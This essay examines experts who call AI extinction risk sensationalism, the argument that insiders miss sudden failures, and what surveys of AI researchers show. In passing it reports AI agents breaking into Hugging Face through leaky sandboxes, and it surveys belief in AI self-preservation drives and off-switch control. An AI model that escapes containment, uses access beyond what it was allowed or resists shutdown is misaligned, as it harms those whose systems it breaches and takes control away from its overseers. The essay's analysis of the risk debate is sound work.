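# Experts Who Call AI Risk Sensationalism, and Why Insiders Can Miss Sudden Failures

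## What the dismissive experts say, and the argument against relying on them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will cause society-wide or global harm, up to human extinction. Researchers who know the technology well disagree enormously about how large this risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero. Experts whose estimates are close to LeCun's often call the warnings hype or science fiction. Critics commonly reply, without addressing these experts' reasons, that people close to a technology are usually confident it is safe and are badly placed to foresee an abrupt failure.

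On 17 September 2026 Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-teaching company Coursera, told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction are "much more science fiction than science". He was responding to a series of warnings from people inside the AI companies, which began with a researcher's resignation nine days earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, recalls that Ng had already told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that he does accept that AI carries risks, including cybersecurity, and wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems".

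Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies, had reached a similar verdict a week before. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told Cooper, a television presenter, that he need not worry about humans going extinct by 2030. Marcus expects superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond that of humans) to arrive eventually, but he says he has not read a careful explanation of how it would kill every human, even if it had a motive to.

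Experts who dismiss the extinction headlines can still hold very different beliefs. Marcus accepts a much longer list of risks than Ng does. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus wrote in July 2025 that he had raised his estimate of extinction from vanishingly small to maybe 3 per cent, mostly because he could picture a powerful and reckless owner spreading an AI that nobody properly controlled. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he warned on Fox Business on 5 October 2026 that AI will lead to deaths and that self-regulation will not be enough. Three per cent is 300,000 times one in 10 million. Marcus gave no time period for his figure, which makes the comparison less exact, but that could hardly account for a difference of five orders of magnitude.

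LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In one incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun calls such episodes "totally preventable". He says the agents did what their makers asked, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini,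 2026), drawing on the same interview, reports that he worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies may shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

LeCun's reassurance is odd because he trusts the machines more than the people in charge of them, adding that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Calling a problem "preventable" also leaves open whether anyone will prevent it.

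### The Mars comparison and the 2016 poll

The dispute goes back to at least 2015, when Andrew Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil because he might as well work on overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* reported the remark, and a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, quotes it at more length. Ng said that Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, and people might be dying there, but that working on the problem today would get nowhere. He did not know when AI might become a worry, and said it might take hundreds or thousands of years. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, but said there that he did expect advanced robots to put people out of work (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

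That same month Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out what the wider field believed. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) answered. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

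Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that his survey asked when superintelligence would arrive but did not ask about danger. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that superintelligence was not a threat. But Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was still worried. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell add that a distant threat can still require action now, as climate change does.

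The objection is sound. Etzioni's figures are good evidence about dates, although 113 Fellows did not reply, but they are not evidence about danger. In his published response, he apologised for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom, defended his article for bringing new data to the question, and left the remaining differences to be settled over time. He did not address the objection to the question he had asked.

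### Four claims that need different evidence

Etzioni shifted from one claim to another, which is easy to do because people who dismiss AI risk seldom make just one claim. Their statements include at least four.

One claim is that the capability is remote. Ng makes it with his Mars comparison, and so does the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, who argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. Evidence for or against this claim would be measurements of progress, an account of what today's systems still lack, and the past record of people who forecast such things. It is the easiest of the four to check, because we will eventually see whether the forecasts were right. For example, a Fellow who chose "more than 25 years" in March 2016 was predicting that superintelligence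 would not arrive before 2041.

Someone can expect the capability soon and still deny that the danger follows from it. A very capable system might have no goals of its own, or might stay under control, or might turn hostile and still be unable to kill everybody. Marcus emphasises the last possibility, as does Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation. In the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer calls the extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined whether nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate manipulation of the climate could cause extinction. They concluded that all three routes required human action and that even then, anyone who tried would have to overcome significant constraints, though they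 allowed that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* similarly distinguishes "crisis risks" that could cost lives from the end of civilisation.

Two separate kinds of evidence bear on this. Experiments and incident reports can show how capable systems behave when their instructions conflict with their situation. Whether a hostile system could cause human extinction is a question for epidemiologists, soldiers and engineers, and skill at training neural networks doesn't help much in answering it. Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions applies to low estimates of the risk as well as high ones, since nobody can test a forecast of one in 10 million over a century either.

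Other critics say that present harms matter more. The L.A. Times cites environmental damage from data centres and the loss of jobs. *A response to the Richards et al* quotes Blake Richards and three co-authors, who fear that talk of a rogue superintelligence will draw regulators and researchers away from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. These critics have to show both that the present harms are larger in expectation and that attention to one set of dangers reduces attention to the other. The second claim is doubtful in at least one case. Constantin notes that a single recital of the European Union's AI Act lists cyberattacks, disinformation and major accidents alongside the loss of human control over AI.

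The claim that present harms matter more depends on how likely a catastrophe is, because expected harm depends on probability. With about eight billion people alive, Ng's estimate of one in 10 million implies 800 expected deaths over a century, fewer than road accidents cause in a day. Marcus's estimate of 3 per cent implies 240 million. Critics who make this claim are therefore assuming an answer about AI's capability and danger, usually without stating it.

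The remaining claim is that the warnings serve the people who give them. Ng thinks the industry stokes fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. He makes the case at greater length in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in The Batch, where he says a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their products to excite investors. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes the investor Steve Eisman, who believes that companies with no lasting advantage over their rivals are trying to "manufacture a crisis" that will bring regulation. The relevant evidence concerns motive: who gains, what the speakers say in private, and whether they act as if they believe their warnings. Proof of a bad motive would make a warning less informative, but it would not make the warning false or show whether the capability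 is near.

### Insiders, reassurances and sudden failures

An insider is someone who builds, runs, studies or regulates a technology professionally. The debate over AI risk has insiders on both sides, with Ng, Marcus, LeCun and Etzioni on one side and Russell and the company researchers who raised the warnings of 2026 on the other.

A reassurance is an expert's public statement that a feared harm is negligible, remote or already under control. An alarm is a public statement that a harm is likely, or grave enough to require action now. The same person can make both. Marcus gave a reassurance on 10 September 2026, when he said there would be no extinction by 2030, and an alarm on 5 October, when he said that AI will cause deaths and that voluntary measures will not be enough.

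A sudden failure is a serious failure that follows little or no decline in the measures that those in charge were watching. Because this definition depends on what they were watching, it covers two kinds of failure that should be distinguished. Some failures are physically abrupt. A sheet of glass under a growing load barely bends before it shatters. Others develop slowly, and only the surprise is abrupt. A steel cable can rust for years inside its sheath while inspectors measure how far the bridge sags, find no change, and report no problem.

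An outsider would have been as surprised as the engineer when the glass broke, and the protection against that kind of failure is to keep the load far below the limit. But anyone who had opened the cable's sheath would have known beforehand that it was going to part. "The insiders were blind" fairly describes only failures like the cable's. If LeCun is right about the Hugging Face break-in, the sandboxes were leaky before any agent got out of them, which makes it that kind of failure.

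### Rutherford and Szilard, September 1933

Dafoe and Russell use an episode from nuclear physics to show the danger of trusting a confident expert. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, in which a nucleus struck by a neutron releases energy and more than one new neutron. Those neutrons strike other nuclei, and the reaction multiplies. Detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years.

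"Within a day" needs qualifying. Szilard had the idea on 12 September, but he did not yet know of an element that would behave as it required. The discovery of uranium fission in late 1938 supplied one. Still, Rutherford had ruled out the whole prospect, and Szilard found a way past his objection in less than a day. The episode shows that the most eminent expert in a field can be flatly wrong about what the field will make possible, even when the answer is within reach.

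The story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" cannot establish how often experts make such mistakes. People remember it because he was wrong. Nobody counts the times eminent physicists rightly dismissed a scheme, as with every perpetual-motion machine so far, so we have no error rate. Rutherford also misjudged whether atomic power was feasible, not whether reactors would be safe, so his mistake bears on the claim that superintelligence is remote but hardly on the claim that it would be harmless. And Szilard was a physicist too, so one insider corrected another, which weakens the story as evidence that outsiders see further.

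### The argument from insider blindness

A better argument than a single anecdote would explain why insiders in general should be expected to miss sudden failures. That argument has six steps.

1. People choose their field. Those who think a technology dangerous are less likely to enter it, or to stay, so the insiders who remain lean towards confidence.
2. Insiders learn mostly from ordinary days. A technology that fails disastrously once in fifty years gives them, in most years, exactly the experience that a safe one would.
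3. When an organisation sees a warning sign and nothing bad follows, its members come to treat the sign as normal.
4. A calculated risk covers the failures that the analysts thought of. It usually leaves out the chance that the calculation is itself wrong.
5. Some AI systems can fail without any earlier decline in the measures that insiders watch.
6. Insiders would therefore tend to give reassurances whether or not a sudden failure was on the way.

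The first five are claims of fact, and each could be false, or true only of some fields, even if the others are true. The sixth follows only if enough of those five hold for AI.

The weaker of two possible conclusions is that a reassurance is weak evidence of safety. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the technology is safe after a reassurance equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(reassurance | safe) / P(reassurance | failure coming). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener starts at 9 to 1 in favour of safety, which is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If experts would reassure the public 90 per cent of the time when the technology is safe and 10 per cent of the time when a failure is coming, the ratio is 9. The odds rise to 81 to 1, and the chance of disaster drops to about 1.2 per cent. If insider blindness means that experts would reassure the public 80 per cent of the time even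 when a failure is coming, the ratio is 1.125, and the chance of disaster drops only to about 9 per cent. The reassurance does not make disaster more likely in either case. The weak conclusion therefore leaves the listener roughly where they started, and any reason to fear AI has to come from somewhere else.

The discount for insider blindness also applies only to claims that rest on an expert's authority. When Marcus asks how a superintelligence would get from wanting people dead to killing all of them, he is giving a reason, and facts about his career do not answer it. Like the charge that the warnings are self-serving, the argument from insider blindness is weak here because it judges a statement by the speaker's situation.

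The six steps don't support the strong conclusion, that insiders judge worse than outsiders, because none of them mentions outsiders. Supporting it would require comparing what insiders and outsiders said about the same hazard at the same time, and then checking who was right. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, for the finding that domain experts consistently overestimate, rather than underestimate, the risks from their own field. If that held for AI, an insider's reassurance would deserve extra weight, because it would go against the usual bias, and an insider's alarm would deserve less. Marcus already treats the alarms of 2026 somewhat this way. He accepts that employees of the AI companies can testify to what their colleagues believe, but he sees less reason to credit them with expertise about how the world works outside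 their technical field.

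## What surveys of AI researchers show

Ng, LeCun and Marcus give only their own views, and Etzioni's 2016 poll was about dates rather than danger. In later surveys about danger, the share of AI researchers who dismissed it ranged from about 1 per cent to 43 per cent, depending on the question.

### How many researchers dismiss the risk

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth round, for which Grace's team collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents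 gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent, up from a median of 5 per cent in the 2023 round.

The typical respondent therefore does not dismiss the risk. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, so about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less. Fewer can share Ng's view, because 1 per cent is 100,000 times his estimate of one in 10 million. Marcus's estimate of 3 per cent, which covers extinction alone, is already above the bottom quarter.

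This complicates the argument from insider blindness, whose last step is that insiders tend to give reassurances whether or not a failure is coming. Most of these insiders gave no reassurance when asked for a number in a survey. Those who speak publicly may be more confident than the rest, or people may say different things in a questionnaire and on television.

For a University College London (UCL) survey, Ananya Karanam and her colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6 per cent of them, misuse in 9.9 per cent, misinformation in 8.8 per cent and the effect on jobs in 7.1 per cent. Existential risk came up in 3.4 per cent, which put it outside the top ten, and the alignment and control of AI in another 4.0 per cent. Karanam calls the results a corrective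 to media hype about extinction.

The UCL answers suggest that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers. They also support critics who say that present harms matter more, at least as evidence of what researchers worry about. But respondents named their greatest worry and did not estimate how likely any outcome was. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still answer "misinformation", because misinformation is already here. Outright dismissal was rare in the UCL answers too. Only 1.4 per cent said that nothing worried them, and 5.1 per cent named hype, a category that includes complaints about companies overselling their products.

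### Field's nine statements

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked what else the dismissive researchers believe, which neither of the other surveys covered. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 per cent) answered. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his survey. One year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role, or one accepted paper, was enough to qualify.

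To find out what sceptics object to, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. He turned the top nine into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the mean rating in each professional group.

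| Statement (some shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
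| 5. Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

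The survey had 111 respondents, but the professional groups within it were small. Field reports that 9.3 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten people. However, his percentages for the professions only correspond to whole numbers of people if 86 answered that question, which makes eight safety researchers. The mean ratings in the table fit seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. With groups this small, the gap between industry (3.57) and academics (3.27) on whether the risks are overstated is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. The gap between academics and safety researchers (1.57) is too large to be easily explained by chance. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so their answers may reflect that programme more than their profession.

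Field finds two clusters of belief. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", people who think that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They want AGI sooner and are less familiar with the safety literature. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who think that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation also tend to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

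These are clusters of answers, and the 111 respondents do not fall neatly into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that minimum, answers to one statement account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in answers to the other. The average ratings of both academics and industry staff were also near the middle of the scale on most of the statements that define the clusters.

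The groups gave similar answers on self-preservation. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether such drives will emerge, and the other two groups about 3.35. They differed much more on the off switch, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and the other two groups 2.93 and 2.71. So the typical academic in this sample leans slightly towards thinking that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, but is much less sure than a safety researcher that this would stop anyone from turning them off. LeCun's "totally preventable" is a similar position.

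In the sample, 43 per cent agreed with one of Statements 5 and 9 and 77 per cent agreed with the other, although the two statements seem opposed. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20 per cent of them agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

A person can consistently believe that AI risks are overstated and that the people building the technology should be concerned about them. The first belief compares the risk with what others say about it, while the second is about whether the risk deserves attention. Someone who has read Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent and thinks the true figure is 2 per cent will agree that the risks are overstated, but may well want researchers to work on a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. An aircraft engineer can likewise think passengers' fear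 of flying is exaggerated and still spend a career preventing crashes. Agreement with statement 5 is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers dismiss the risk. The 42 per cent who agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about come closer to dismissing it, although their answers also depended on when they expected AGI to arrive.

A newer poll shows the same overlap between concern and optimism. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Nearly 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. But 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, so at least 12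 per cent must have held both views. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that most researchers had come to dismiss the risk.

### Whether the least concerned know the least

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it. He asked respondents how well they knew terms including "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on). People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

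His abstract overstates how unfamiliar the experts were with instrumental convergence. It gives 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" the term, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In his table of familiarity, 63 per cent had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it.

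A more serious problem is that the finding rests on very few people. Only 20 to 26 people knew scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent of them who agreed with the off-switch statement were three or four people. The seven safety researchers were probably in this group, and their mean of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, three or four of the remaining 13 to 19 people agreed, or a little over a fifth. That is still below 41 per cent, but with so few people the difference could be chance. The correlation of −0.23 also accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

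The correlation also doesn't show whether reading about instrumental convergence makes people worry or worried people seek out such reading. Field's survey included one test of whether exposure to the arguments changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked them to rate the statements again afterwards. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to establish an effect. But only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 for each text, and reading a short excerpt is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

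In 2023 AI Impacts ran a related test with far more people, asking its 2,778 survey respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5 per cent. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This doesn't refute Field, because people can think about a subject without knowing its literature. But if unfamiliarity were the main source of dismissal, the people who had given the question little thought should have been clearly more dismissive, and they weren't.

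The safety researchers in Field's sample also had gaps in their knowledge. They knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning topics, such as Markov random fields, which model variables that depend on one another. A sceptic could argue just as fairly that alarm comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work. Field's better argument, which he takes from Yampolskiy, doesn't depend on a correlation between knowledge and concern. AI researchers specialise, and being good at computer vision does not make someone an expert on AI safety, just as a software developer is not automatically an expert on computer security.

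### Who answers, and who declines

About nine in ten of the people Field and AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and they might think differently from those who did. Of the 19,874 researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey, fewer than 800 are known to have given extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10 per cent or more. Any estimate for the whole group depends on how closely the people who did not reply resemble those who did.

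AI Impacts has tried harder than most to get a balanced sample. Its invitations describe the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it pays people $50 to take part. In 2023, 15 per cent of those it contacted answered, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers with a special interest in AI safety probably reply more often. But only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the median stays at 5 per cent without them. AI Impacts, itself a rival surveyor, fairly contrasts its response rate with the 4 per cent of a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which from its size appears to be the UCL survey.

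None of this covers researchers who refuse because they object to such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could say why, and twelve used it. Two of them refused partly because they expected research like this to help the campaign to slow AI down, or to draw attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". The second reason resembles the fear Richards and his co-authors expressed about talk of rogue superintelligence. People who refuse on these grounds are probably less worried about extinction than average, so their absence would raise the reported risk.

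Twelve volunteers cannot show how common such refusals are, but one can estimate their effect on the results. AI Impacts suggests 10 per cent of non-respondents as a possible figure, though it thinks this is too high. If the figure were correct, these people would make up about 9 per cent of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered 1 per cent or less, the share of researchers at 1 per cent or less would rise from about 25 to about 32 per cent. To pull the median down to 1 per cent, dismissive researchers would have to be only a third as likely to reply as everyone else. That is not impossible, but nothing in the evidence suggests a difference that large.

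Two other gaps in the 2023 sample probably affect the reported risk in opposite ways. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates, which lowers the reported risk. Women also replied less often, but they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, which probably raises it. AI Impacts thinks the second effect is limited because women were only about one in ten of the researchers.

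### What the wording does

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers more than any plausible bias in the sample. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks a similar-sounding question about when it will be possible to automate every occupation. According to Portfolio, researchers in the latest round gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098.

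The extinction questions have a similar flaw. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions: a general one, one limited to the next 100 years, and one limited to catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general version and 10 per cent for one of the narrower versions, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the figures do not precisely measure a settled belief.

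All three versions of the question also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts thinks, based on respondents' written comments, that many had something other than literal extinction in mind. This narrows the disagreement with Ng and Marcus, who were denying that AI will kill everybody, because a researcher could agree with them and still answer 10 per cent.

The format of the answer may matter most. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first showed people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A drop of that size would reduce 5 per cent to near Ng's one in 10 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that people who believe the chance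 is tiny would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. It adds that many respondents gave figures far above 5 per cent, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a very small number. These are good replies, but the experiment is cheap and somebody should run it on AI researchers.

Even professional forecasters can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, at first presented one result as a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, and that share need not be close to the probability. The institute corrected the description after a reader's critique, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

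### Who counts as an expert

The choice of respondents can matter more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject put a version of AI Impacts' question to their audience. The median answer before anyone had spoken was around 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had altered the wording slightly and two years had passed, but the main reason for the difference is surely that people worried about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

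Selecting respondents by profession can have the same effect less visibly. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent by 2030. According to the study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 99 per cent of those experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They know the subject better than most people who publish machine-learning papers, but few people who think AI risk is imaginary would work on it for that long. The study also counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a much lower bar than extinction.

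Surveys of people who build AI may lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. But researchers can be optimistic about AI's capabilities without being confident that it is safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, said 2028, and the general public said 2037. The public seems to worry about AI even though it expects slower progress than the experts do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans think its development is too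 fast and only 8 per cent think it too slow.

The surveys have the least data on staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the insiders who matter most to the argument. These staff publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its addresses, and Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented as a result. Only nine of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* worked at such a company. Field's 14 industry respondents were, if anything, more dismissive than the academics he surveyed, but he counted as "industry" any engineer or researcher who works on machine learning for a business.

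*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) provides some evidence about the missing group. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading figures from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. Interviews with 25 prominent people can't show how common these views are among others, but they give reason to doubt that the insiders closest to the most powerful systems are the most dismissive.

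## Who becomes an insider, and how confidence varies with distance

People become insiders by choosing a field, training in it, taking a job and settling into a professional role. At each stage, they could come to see less risk in the technology without learning anything new about its safety.

Self-selection can make people in a field more confident than outsiders that its technology is safe, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 1,000 students think a technology is dangerous. If 10 per cent of the unworried students go into the field and only 2 per cent of the worried ones do, it gains 50 confident recruits and 10 worried ones, so five in six recruits are confident.

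Training teaches facts, some of which are evidence of safety. But students also learn from teachers who chose the field before them, and they spend most of their time on problems the field already knows how to solve. Hazards that once seemed strange become familiar, even if they are as large as ever. Employers then give new staff a salary, colleagues and a stake in the project, and those who come to doubt the project tend to leave. People whose job is to advance a technology see caution cause delays and lose customers every week, but they rarely see the accidents it prevented.

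### Confidence before expertise

Much of the evidence on these stages comes from nuclear power. Lennart Sjöberg, who studied risk perception at the Stockholm School of Economics, describes a Swedish study in which 137 experts and 1,099 members of the public rated nuclear risk. Sixty-five per cent of the public rated it above "very small", but very few of the experts did.

Sjöberg (1992), in *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, gives two reasons to doubt that the experts' greater knowledge fully explains their lower ratings of risk. The first is that within the general population, people who know more about a risk rate it only slightly lower. The correlation is about 0.2, so knowledge accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in their ratings. This argument is weak because hardly anyone in the general population knows much about reactors, so comparing them with one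 another cannot show what an engineer's knowledge would do. Sjöberg accepts that knowledge and perceived risk are clearly correlated once the experts are included.

His other reason is better because it concerns the order of events. He and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg surveyed Swedish pupils aged 18 and 19 who were studying science, technology, social science or the humanities. Pupils on the programmes that led to university science and technology were much less concerned about nuclear risks than the others. This gap was even larger than the gap between the sexes that researchers always find when they ask about radiation. Some of these pupils would later become nuclear experts, but none were experts when they were surveyed.

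So at least part of the difference between experts and the public probably exists before the experts start work in the industry. But the study isn't a perfect test of self-selection, because the science pupils had already had more science lessons than the humanities pupils, which may explain some of their confidence. Sjöberg also doesn't report following the pupils into their careers, so we don't know whether those who joined the nuclear industry had been the most confident. A better study would question children before they choose what to study and again 15 years later.

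None of this shows who was right about nuclear power. A pupil might have been confident because she understood radioactive decay better than her classmates, or because her father worked at the plant. Self-selection explains why a belief is common in a profession, but a belief that spreads for a bad reason can still be true.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they were confident before they entered the field. If 100 engineers already felt confident about reactors when they left school, their agreement does not count as 100 independent judgments. Knowing how many changed their minds after starting work, and in which direction, would be more informative.

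Self-selection also requires people to have an opinion about the danger when they choose their field. Students who took up neural networks decades ago probably didn't ask whether the technology might end humanity. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all made that choice, and they now disagree about the risk. A student who chooses machine learning in 2026 has almost certainly heard the warnings, so the effect should be stronger among recent recruits. Self-selection can also bring in people who take the risk seriously, since some join AI companies because they are worried.

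### Discipline and employer

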